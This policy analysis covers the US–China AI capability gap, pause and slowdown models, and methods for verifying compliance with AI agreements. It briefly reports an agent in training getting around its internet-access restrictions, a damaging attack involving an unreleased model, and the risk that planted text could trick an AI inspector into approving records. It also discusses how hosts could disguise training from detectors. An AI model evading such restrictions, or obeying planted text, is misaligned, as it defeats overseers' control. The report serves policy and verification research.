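Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that the best available model has improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

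The gap was narrower than average in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, against 162.5 for Anthropic's Fable 5, then the best American model. An American model had first passed Kimi K3's score on March 5, so the lag was about 4.4 months. This estimate is imprecise because Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. American models passed the low end of that range about seven months before Kimi K3's release and the high end about three months before.

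The lag also depends on which Chinese model is measured. The US government's testing center estimated in April that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Epoch AI's scores give a similar 8.5 months for the model DeepSeek released that month. But Kimi K2.6, a better model that Moonshot had released four days earlier, was only five months behind.

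Other measures make China look even closer. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart and described the gap as largely closed, according to Caixin Global (2026). Such percentages are hard to interpret. Kimi K3 and Fable 5 differ on Epoch AI's scale by only 3.2% of Fable 5's score, yet American developers took more than four months to make a similar gain.

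Results on particular tasks vary even more. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which results to publish, so these counts probably overstate how well the model performs. But independent rankings also put Kimi K3 near the top, and Interconnects reports that it came first in one for building websites and other user interfaces.

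Some commentators concluded that the gap had nearly vanished. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put it at a couple of weeks, and quoted a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of American model. Kimi K3 is almost level on Epoch AI's index with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only seven weeks earlier. But OpenAI had released a slightly better model than either in March. The March date is more useful for judging a pause, because it shows how long ago an American company could already do what a Chinese company has just done.

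All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, so the true American lead may be longer than the comparisons suggest. Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

### Why the lead in chips is so much larger

The American lead in computing power is far bigger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, puts it at about nine to one. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one, but doesn't cite a source.

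An analysis in an Anthropic policy paper estimates that the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main chip designer, will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, as The Decoder reports. That gap makes the American lead look enormous, but it doesn't measure how much computing power Chinese developers can use, because they also get Nvidia chips. Some are smuggled, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes Chinese firms renting others remotely in Southeast Asian data centers.

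America's large advantage in chips gives it a lead of only a few months, for three reasons. First, several American companies share the chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Second, research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack thinks a 3.5-fold advantage might make research 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. Third, Chinese developers learn from American ones. They can read published methods and use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

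Computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run, so the United States could put far more AI to work than China even if their best models were equally good. It also affects how quickly a country could speed up again after a pause.

### Stopping, capping and slowing

If China is seven months behind and both countries improve by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, the gap is about 9 points (8.75 before rounding). The table shows how the gap would change if Chinese developers kept up their pace wherever the rules allowed.

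| Arrangement | American progress (points a year) | Chinese progress (points a year) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States stops alone | 0 | 15 | Parity in 7 months |
| The United States halves its speed alone | 7.5 | 15 | Parity in 14 months |
| Both accept a level cap at today's American frontier | 0 | 15 until it reaches the cap | Parity in 7 months, then both stay there |
| Both halve their speed | 7.5 | 7.5 | The gap stays at 9 points, which now take 14 months to cross |
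| Both stop where they are | 0 | 0 | The gap stays at 9 points |

Under a level cap, the United States would lose its whole lead even if both countries obeyed, because it would have to stop at the cap while China caught up. China might well prefer a cap for this reason. A shared speed limit should appeal more to Washington, since it keeps the gap in points the same and doubles it in months. A cap below the level of existing Chinese models, like the one in the MIRI draft, would avoid the problem at first by stopping both countries at once.

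With the July figures of a 5-point lead and 14 points of progress a year, the United States could stop for only about four and a half months before losing its lead. These estimates all assume that China would move just as fast with nobody ahead of it to learn from.

### How catching up slows down

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption. The paper is a preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. Gan reports checking all of the output.

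In the model a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds *a* points a month. Learning from the leader adds a fixed fraction *δ* of the gap *G* between them, so the follower learns a lot when it is far behind and very little when it is close. If the leader stops, and the follower's own research continues at a steady speed, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

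In the nine-point example, suppose that 80% of China's progress comes from learning from American work. Chinese developers then gain 1 point a month that way and 0.25 from their own work. Seven months after an American halt, when they would have caught up under the simple calculation, they would still be 2.7 points behind. Closing that gap would take another seven months, so the American lead would last fourteen months. If only half of China's progress came from learning, the lead would last just under ten months.

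In Gan's main case, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up once the leader halts. Gan took the twelve months as an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model to reproduce it. That adjustment implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, a share nobody has measured directly. The model gives a good reason to think a halted leader would stay ahead for longer than its original lead, but it can't establish that the leader would stay ahead for twice as long.

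It also suggests that slowing down is much safer for the leader than stopping. A leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research is never overtaken. In the nine-point example, the leader would need to advance only 3 points a year. If the United States alone slowed to 7.5 points a year, the gap would shrink towards 3.3 points and stay there, whereas in the table above China drew level in fourteen months. But the United States would have less room to stop later, because China could close a 3.3-point gap in about eight months.

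The way a country slows down also affects the risk. Gan simulates a rule under which researchers must use an older model to build the next one, which resembles Amodei's waiting period. With no rival, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. If only one country applies it while a follower races at full speed, the rule raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 87%, because the delay falls mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The starting risks are again the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

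In the simulation, a twelve-month American pause spent on safety research lowers the worldwide risk from 80% to 29%, and a shared pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. Sharing helps because the pause can then last longer, which lowers the risk to 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. However, Gan assumes that the first country to finish developing its AI removes the danger from the other's. Without that assumption, the risk is 94% with the one-year American pause and 79% with the two-year shared pause.

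### Why a shared pause has a time limit

In a shared pause, both countries freeze their best models, so the gap in capability stays the same. But they keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A country that starts a secret project after a year of pausing therefore has four times the computing power it had when the pause began. It needs less time to surpass the leader's frozen model, so the leader has less time to notice and respond.

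To find out when this would break the agreement, Gan sets up a game. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower refuses, both race. If the follower accepts, each country pays its share of the monitoring in advance, then decides whether to comply or advance in secret. If inspectors discover a secret project in time, the other country restarts its own program and the race resumes.

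Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a breakout that goes unanswered and 1 for an open race. By the compliance condition in the previous section, inspectors must have at least a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, since (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) is 0.32. They have twelve months to do so at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. To keep the same 32% chance, the countries have to pay for increasingly intensive monitoring.

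Restraint is worth 2.5 to each side and racing is worth 1, so neither would give up more than 1.5 for the agreement.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret follower project needs to catch up (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | What each country still gains over racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
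| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when a secret project would need 6.9 months to catch up. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Month 0 is when the pause starts, once AI can automate machine learning engineering, so these figures don't give a calendar date for a treaty signed today.

### How far month 18.9 moves

The payoffs and the price of monitoring are invented, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a great deal:

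| Change to the main case | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 60% of control after an open race, instead of half | 2.9 |
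| The leader could also cheat faster as its computing power grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The result changes most with the cost of monitoring and with how evenly matched the two countries are. A follower that had the leader's computing power but was still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, even at the start. The disagreement over whether the American advantage in chips is nine to one or five to one therefore matters for a treaty as well as for a race.

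The game also uses milder risks than Gan's own simulation. With the simulated risks, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a restart less dangerous, and the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

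Gan also assumes that a leader overtaken during the pause loses its strategic position, and this assumption works in the opposite direction. But in the simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for three years, the leader still finishes first after it restarts, because its research is so much faster. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains little by cheating. The time limit matters if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for instance because the follower could use it for cyberattacks.

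Even while the agreement holds, it probably offers less protection than a government would want. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

The estimate of month 18.9 is too unreliable to plan a treaty around. The more reliable result is that the time to respond shrinks as computing power grows, even if the two countries' published models don't change. Negotiators could require faster detection each year or schedule an earlier restart, as Gan suggests. They could also limit the growth of computing power, which in the model would stop the response time from shrinking.

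### The companies' own pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which provides a little real evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI halted other training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

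Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a smaller interruption in the summer, before the company's six-week delay to pretraining. The company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's rivals carried on, with xAI, Google and DeepSeek each releasing a model on August 12 or 13, according to Epoch AI's data. They must have trained those models earlier, so the releases don't show that they took advantage of OpenAI's troubles. The pauses were also very short compared with the lead. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point and six weeks about 1.6 points, both less than the margin of error on a single model's score. A company can evidently stop for that long without visible loss, but that is little evidence of what would happen if a country stopped for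 a year.

Parrack concludes, more hopefully, that a steadier pace might be no slower overall if it avoided setbacks like the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release, which delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. That is plausible if haste caused the accidents, but OpenAI could have prevented them without slowing down if the cause was weak containment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. It used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

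As in the nine-point example, the reasoning is that a developer with no lead falls behind as soon as it stops, and the competitor builds the dangerous model anyway. But under the new condition, the promise no longer applies when the race is closest. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that is also when the leading team can take the fewest precautions without losing its lead.

### Is slowing down a gift to China?

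Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that Amodei's plan threatens both ways to win the AI race. One is to reach superintelligence first. The other is to supply the open-weight models that the rest of the world builds on, which anyone can download and modify. China already leads in supplying these models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and Leavy fears that developing countries will come to depend on Chinese technology.

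The point about open weights is a fair objection to some of Amodei's rules. A requirement that companies be able to withdraw dangerous models would rule out open release, because a company can't recall a model that people have already copied. The objection is weaker against a speed limit on the frontier, since American companies could still release open models below the frontier. But those models would have to be good to compete. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average.

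Amodei partly accepts the point about superintelligence. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk about American safety legislation, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". NDTV reports that in September he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and to restrict China's access to chips and distillation. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he also acknowledges that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

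The best reply to Leavy is that a lead is worth having partly because it gives a country time to work on safety. If the United States races all the way, it will build the first dangerous system seven months before China does, with no more preparation than if the two countries had been level. If it spent three of those months on alignment and security, it would still be four months ahead.

Parrack adds that the capability lead was never secure, because China could erase much of it overnight by stealing a model's weights. Laboratories could use a slowdown to protect those weights. Gan's model supports this. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity extends it only to 13.3.

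Parrack also thinks the United States has room to slow down because its more durable advantage is in chips. With 3.5 times the computing power, an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed using less than a third of its chips, and use the rest for safety work and customers. This depends on China's computing power staying divided among its companies. Suppose the United States has five times as much computing power as China, split equally among four companies (a split invented for illustration), and China puts all of its computing power into one project. Each American company would then have 1.25 times as much as the Chinese project, and very little to spare.

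The lead is also short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. On the simple calculation, the average gap would allow seven months of that work, and July's gap would allow about four. If China depends on American research as heavily as Gan assumes, those figures roughly double to fourteen and nine months. Even then, the United States would have used up its entire lead, and a second year would require China to slow down too.

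## Checking declared data centers

If China agreed to slow AI development alongside the United States, each government would want evidence of compliance from inside the other's data centers. Each would declare its large data centers by reporting them to the other and opening them to agreed checks. But data centers hold model weights, training methods, customers' data and sometimes military work, and neither government wants its rival to see these.

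### Why governments resist inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that rivals should usually be able to find a deal that suits both, since building weapons often leaves them poorer and no safer. Rivals seldom reach one, because monitoring strict enough to deter cheating may also expose weaknesses that an enemy could attack. In one of the paper's cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the government feared that inspectors would learn things its enemies could use against it.

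Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 60 to China and an open race is worth 40. China would then accept inspections that exposed secrets worth up to 20. The two governments could make a deal if checks strict enough to deter cheating exposed secrets worth 10, but not if they exposed secrets worth 30, even though both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

Technology could help if it let inspectors confirm compliance while seeing less. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a detailed plan for this. It is a RAND working paper, based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and has not gone through formal peer review. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

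- The declared computing happened as the host country described it.
- That computing followed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The host has no large undeclared clusters.

The last of these means searching for hidden sites, which is a separate problem. A government that wanted to cheat would pick whichever requirement was easiest to get around. A 95% chance of catching false records is therefore worth little if a second job on the same chips would usually go unnoticed.

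Baker and colleagues designed the plan for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the round figure used earlier, 2,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations in two months, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft. Methods that work at this scale could still miss smaller training runs that the MIRI draft would forbid.

### Declaring the chips and counting them

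The host would begin by declaring its clusters, their owners and the number of chips in each. The simplest way to confirm the declaration, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), is for inspectors to visit, count the chips, and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately if they allowed the visits.

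Baker and colleagues would borrow two practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency uses cameras that show signs of any tampering, and its inspectors compare buildings with their plans during construction to rule out hidden rooms. For AI, inspectors could also track a random sample of chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

Chips might one day confirm their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, signing each answer with a secret key. A very quick answer would show that the chip was nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. Anyone who extracted the key could send the same answers from another country, so Scher and Thiergart think the method would probably require better security than current chips have.

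Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can calculate how much computing it could have done. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. In the rest of the procedure, inspectors try to account for those hours.

### Telling training from other work

Training and inference use electricity differently. In inference, a model passes the text through its weights once to answer a request. In training it does the same, and then the chips work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much computing as the first step. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the power they draw rises and falls regularly.

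Three papers tested ways to detect these patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a separate probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data center.

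| Study | Tested on | Main result | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy | Detects 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Detects 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centers | Detects at least 96% of training in five-minute readings | Detects 27% in five minutes, 87% over a day |

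The chip's own readings are the easiest to collect, but they are reported by software that the host controls. A host could hide the training of a model by sending in readings from a day when it wasn't training one. An inspector's probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it. A single meter for the whole building would be far more practical, but nobody has shown that the simulated results hold in a real data center with tens of thousands of chips.

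Rahman and Tajdari also tested their detector against attempts to evade it. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training, then taught the detector to recognize them. It always caught disguises it had already learned. It did worst against new disguises designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because no one can train a frontier model on a single chip. However, these tests used at most eight chips.

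Disguising a training run also slows it down. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. The best one that Kimpson and colleagues found varies how much work the chips do before each exchange, which makes the timing of the exchanges less regular. In a small real training run, it took 93% more computing to reach the same quality. A country that cheated this way would need almost twice as long to build its model, which would give the other country more time to notice. But the test would have missed about one in eight of the simulated runs with this disguise, however long the monitoring lasted.

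False alarms are also a problem. Rahman and Tajdari report that their detector misclassified other work as training about 3% of the time. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips running only inference would set off about 300 false alarms each time inspectors checked every chip. Inspectors could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more training. Some inference, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, may have the same rhythm as training.

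*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a different approach, in which inspectors get temporary access to the host's hardware, record the electrical signature of each permitted job, and later look for anything that doesn't match. In one experiment, a training job uses spare capacity on a chip that is running real inference. This is an obvious way to cheat at a declared site, because the declared work is still being done.

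All these detectors suit a limit on training, but they would help much less with Amodei's waiting period or the Institute for Progress's conditional scheme, because those depend on what the work is for. The institute suggests that some rules of this kind, such as allowing reinforcement learning only if it makes a model better aligned, may be impossible to verify even in principle.

### Re-running a random sample

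A power reading can show that a chip was training but not which model it trained or on what data. To let inspectors check this, the host would save a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, together with the code and data used between snapshots. It would give inspectors a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The inspectors would then choose segments of the training run at random, rerun each from its starting snapshot, and see whether they got the same result.

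*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar method for customers who want to check a company that trains or runs a model for them. The customer re-runs recorded blocks of work inside secure hardware. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the record, and if the numbers match closely enough, the company did the computation correctly. The numbers will not always match exactly, because different chips and software round numbers differently.

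IFP compares such spot checks to tax audits, which deter cheating although the tax office examines few receipts. If 1% of the recorded computations break the rule, each random check has a 99% chance of missing a violation. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of records hardly affects this result, as long as it is much larger than the number of checks.

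| Share of records that break the rule | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

In the starting case of the earlier compliance example, a 50% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. If 1% of the records contained violations, inspectors could reach that chance with only 69 random checks. But a cheat would try to keep the forbidden work to a tiny share of the records, and inspectors would then need many more checks to have the same chance of finding it.

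These figures assume that every check gives the right answer. If a check detects a violation only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding one, instead of 95%. If rounding makes one honest record in 1,000 look wrong, 300 checks of a fully compliant site have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Inspectors would need to repeat a failed check before accusing anyone.

A host might also fake snapshots that appear to lead to a result it never computed. Inspectors could run further tests to catch such fakes, but Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run as an unsolved problem.

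### Work that nobody recorded

Inspectors draw their 300 checks from the host's own records. If the host trains a forbidden model and keeps it out of the records, none of the records break the rule, so the chance of finding a violation is 1 − 1³⁰⁰ = 0, and more checks would not raise it.

Inspectors would therefore have to compare the recorded work with everything the chips could have done. Suppose the records of the 10,000-chip site account for 6.5 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second, the missing 700,000 chip-hours are enough for 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times the cap in the MIRI draft. The host may say that the chips were idle or waiting for data, which is common in compliant data centers too.

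Power meters can also help reveal hidden jobs. According to Baker and colleagues, signs of a hidden job include declared work that seems to run too slowly and chips that draw more power than the declared work needs. The measurements have to be precise, because a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 278,000 chip-hours, which is only 4% of the month's total at this site and 0.4% at one with 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues expect external sensors to suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared work, but one with a cap as low as MIRI's may not be able to.

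Inspectors could also monitor what leaves a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic between the data center and the outside world. The inspecting country would receive only hashes of the traffic, while the readable data would go to a secure cluster for analysis. The device would make it harder for the host to send a secretly trained model elsewhere, though it would not directly stop the training. The host could still try to carry the model out on a disk, so guards would have to watch the doors. Similar devices on the links between chips could detect the training itself.

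### Reporting only the verdict

Re-running the host's work requires its weights, code and data, which the host wants to protect. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a small trusted cluster that both governments guard. The inspecting country supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the tests. The host controls the room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so that only the agreed result gets out.

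That result could be as short as "compliant" or "not compliant", which is a single bit of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it at one result a day would take about 44 billion years. But if the inspectors choose the tests, a series of one-bit results could still reveal how capable the host's best model is. The host would therefore want to approve the tests in advance, but if it knows too much about them, it can prepare its models to pass.

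IFP describes another way to keep secrets, in which a trusted AI system inspects the records, gives the shortest adequate answer, and then has its memory wiped. The AI could examine things that are hard to check with a fixed test, such as the purpose of an experiment. But the host could plant text in the records that tricks the AI into approving them. The two governments would also have to agree on a model that neither had secretly trained to favor one side. Cryptographic proofs can confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else, but IFP says they still require far too much extra computing for frontier models.

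These methods would solve much of Coe and Vaynman's dilemma for weights and algorithms, but would do much less about military vulnerability. Inspectors who count chips learn how much computing a country has, where it is, and probably where the power comes in, which would help an enemy plan an attack. A meter or network device might also contain a hidden function for spying or sabotage, so both countries would have to examine its design and take samples apart.

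Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although this created the same danger. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because each superpower could still retaliate after losing some of its bases, whereas a country that lost its largest data centers might lose much of its AI capacity at once. Privacy technology therefore makes an agreement more likely when governments mainly fear theft than when they fear a preventive attack.

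### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four requirements by itself, so they don't rely on any single method.

| Layer | What it depends on | How it could fail | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that log their work and run only approved software | The host or the manufacturer exploits a flaw | Much more secure designs, and perhaps new chips to replace old ones |
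| Network taps | Devices that both countries have vetted, and traffic they can read | Encryption, or links without a tap | Taps close to the chips, and software to match traffic with declared work |
| Power and other physical sensors | Sealed meters, and a trusted cluster to re-run work | Small hidden jobs fall within the margin of error | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and tests in real data centers |
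| Whistleblower programs | Employees who know about violations and can report them safely | The host uses a small, loyal team | An agreement on access and protection |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors who can question the right people | Staff lie convincingly | An agreement on who answers what |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Good counterintelligence | Better intelligence on the other country's computing |

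Checks at the chip layer would give the clearest view, because the computation happens there. The UK's AI Security Institute has used early versions of the technology in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. Customers mostly use these features to hide their work from the cloud company that runs the chips, but an agreement would need them to withstand attacks by a government, which has far more resources for breaking them. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. If current chips could not be secured, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

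One layer can catch what another misses because they fail for different reasons. External meters still work if a chipmaker has hidden a flaw in its chips, or if no employee is willing to come forward. Employees can report what meters miss, including attempts to tamper with the meters. To defeat the chip layer, for instance, a government might need engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it in thousands of machines, and any of them might report the effort.

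If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and their failures were independent, together they would have an 87.5% chance of catching it. That figure would be lower if one act of sabotage could defeat several layers at once. For example, a compromised trusted cluster could spoil the analysis of both network traffic and power readings.

The layers that rely on people need little new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But AI systems are taking over more of the work on these projects. A company whose models did most of the research could staff a secret project with a handful of trusted employees. Automated AI research, which worries supporters of a pause, would therefore also weaken the checks that are closest to ready.

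IFP groups the technical methods into four families: meters in data centers, security mechanisms in chips, spot checks that re-run computations, and AI inspectors. It says none is mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the chip, network and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. The 2026 tests are a real advance over proposals alone, but they mainly cover distinguishing training from other work, which is only part of what the chip and sensor layers would have to do.

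### What inspectors could do today

If the United States and China signed an agreement now, they would have to rely on physical access in place of devices that haven't been built yet. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors can often do what these devices would do, if governments let them in. That is correct for counting chips and watching doors, but less clear for software, because an inspector can't tell what chips are computing by standing beside them and would have to look at the host's code.

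A fairly simple measure would be to limit the connections between groups of chips. Training across many groups requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chatbot only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. However, a single group of 128 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days, so the measure would stop frontier training runs but not all the runs MIRI wants to prohibit.

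The surest method is to switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm that a building isn't training anything by using an ordinary electricity meter or by cutting and sealing the cables, and they learn almost nothing about the owner's models. But switching the chips off also ends inference at that site. An agreement that relied on closing data centers would therefore cost much more than the earlier estimates for a pause, which assumed that people could keep using existing models. IFP says governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or shutdowns, and warns that without better verification "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

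Governments could also mix the two. They might close and seal the largest sites, which are the most useful for frontier training, and keep smaller ones open for inference, with slow external links and resident inspectors. This would save part of the income from AI but would be more intrusive.

Supporters and opponents of a pause both have reasons to want better verification tools. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists, co-led by CAISI, to build test clusters and eventually a data center that outsiders can fully verify. It would also hold a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others who cheat. An ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than the $637 billion Anthropic has committed to computing.

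The greater difficulty is the time needed to develop these methods. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. One of the more promising is a secure processor attached to each AI chip. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Even that could take longer than the seven months by which American models lead Chinese ones.

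## Finding hidden computing and forbidden research

Inspectors who count chips and re-run training at declared sites can't find undeclared ones this way, so somebody has to search the rest of the country to rule out large hidden clusters. Critics of pacing think this is hopeless in China. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that AI gives off no gases that satellites could detect, that nobody could inspect companies in such a large authoritarian country, and that a pacing agreement with China would therefore be "unverifiable by its nature".

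A secret project could still leave traces in sales records, in satellite images, on the electricity grid and among the people who work on it. How useful those traces are depends mostly on the project's size.

### Counting chips from the factory

AI chips are easiest to find where they are made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the advanced processors, and three firms make the memory those processors need. Inspectors at these few plants could record each new AI chip and follow it to a declared site. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to hunting for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

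Tracking could in principle reveal even a small diversion, because each chip has its own record. But it can't account for chips that left the factory before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which outsiders can trace 15.7 million to a particular company. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving something like a million unaccounted for, which is their rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

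The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that under Plan A, its proposed US–China agreement, the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, add that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with declared projects.

But 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they could together reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in under an hour. A secret project of that size might stay behind declared projects that kept advancing, but under a freeze it could overtake them all.

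### What smuggling does to the count

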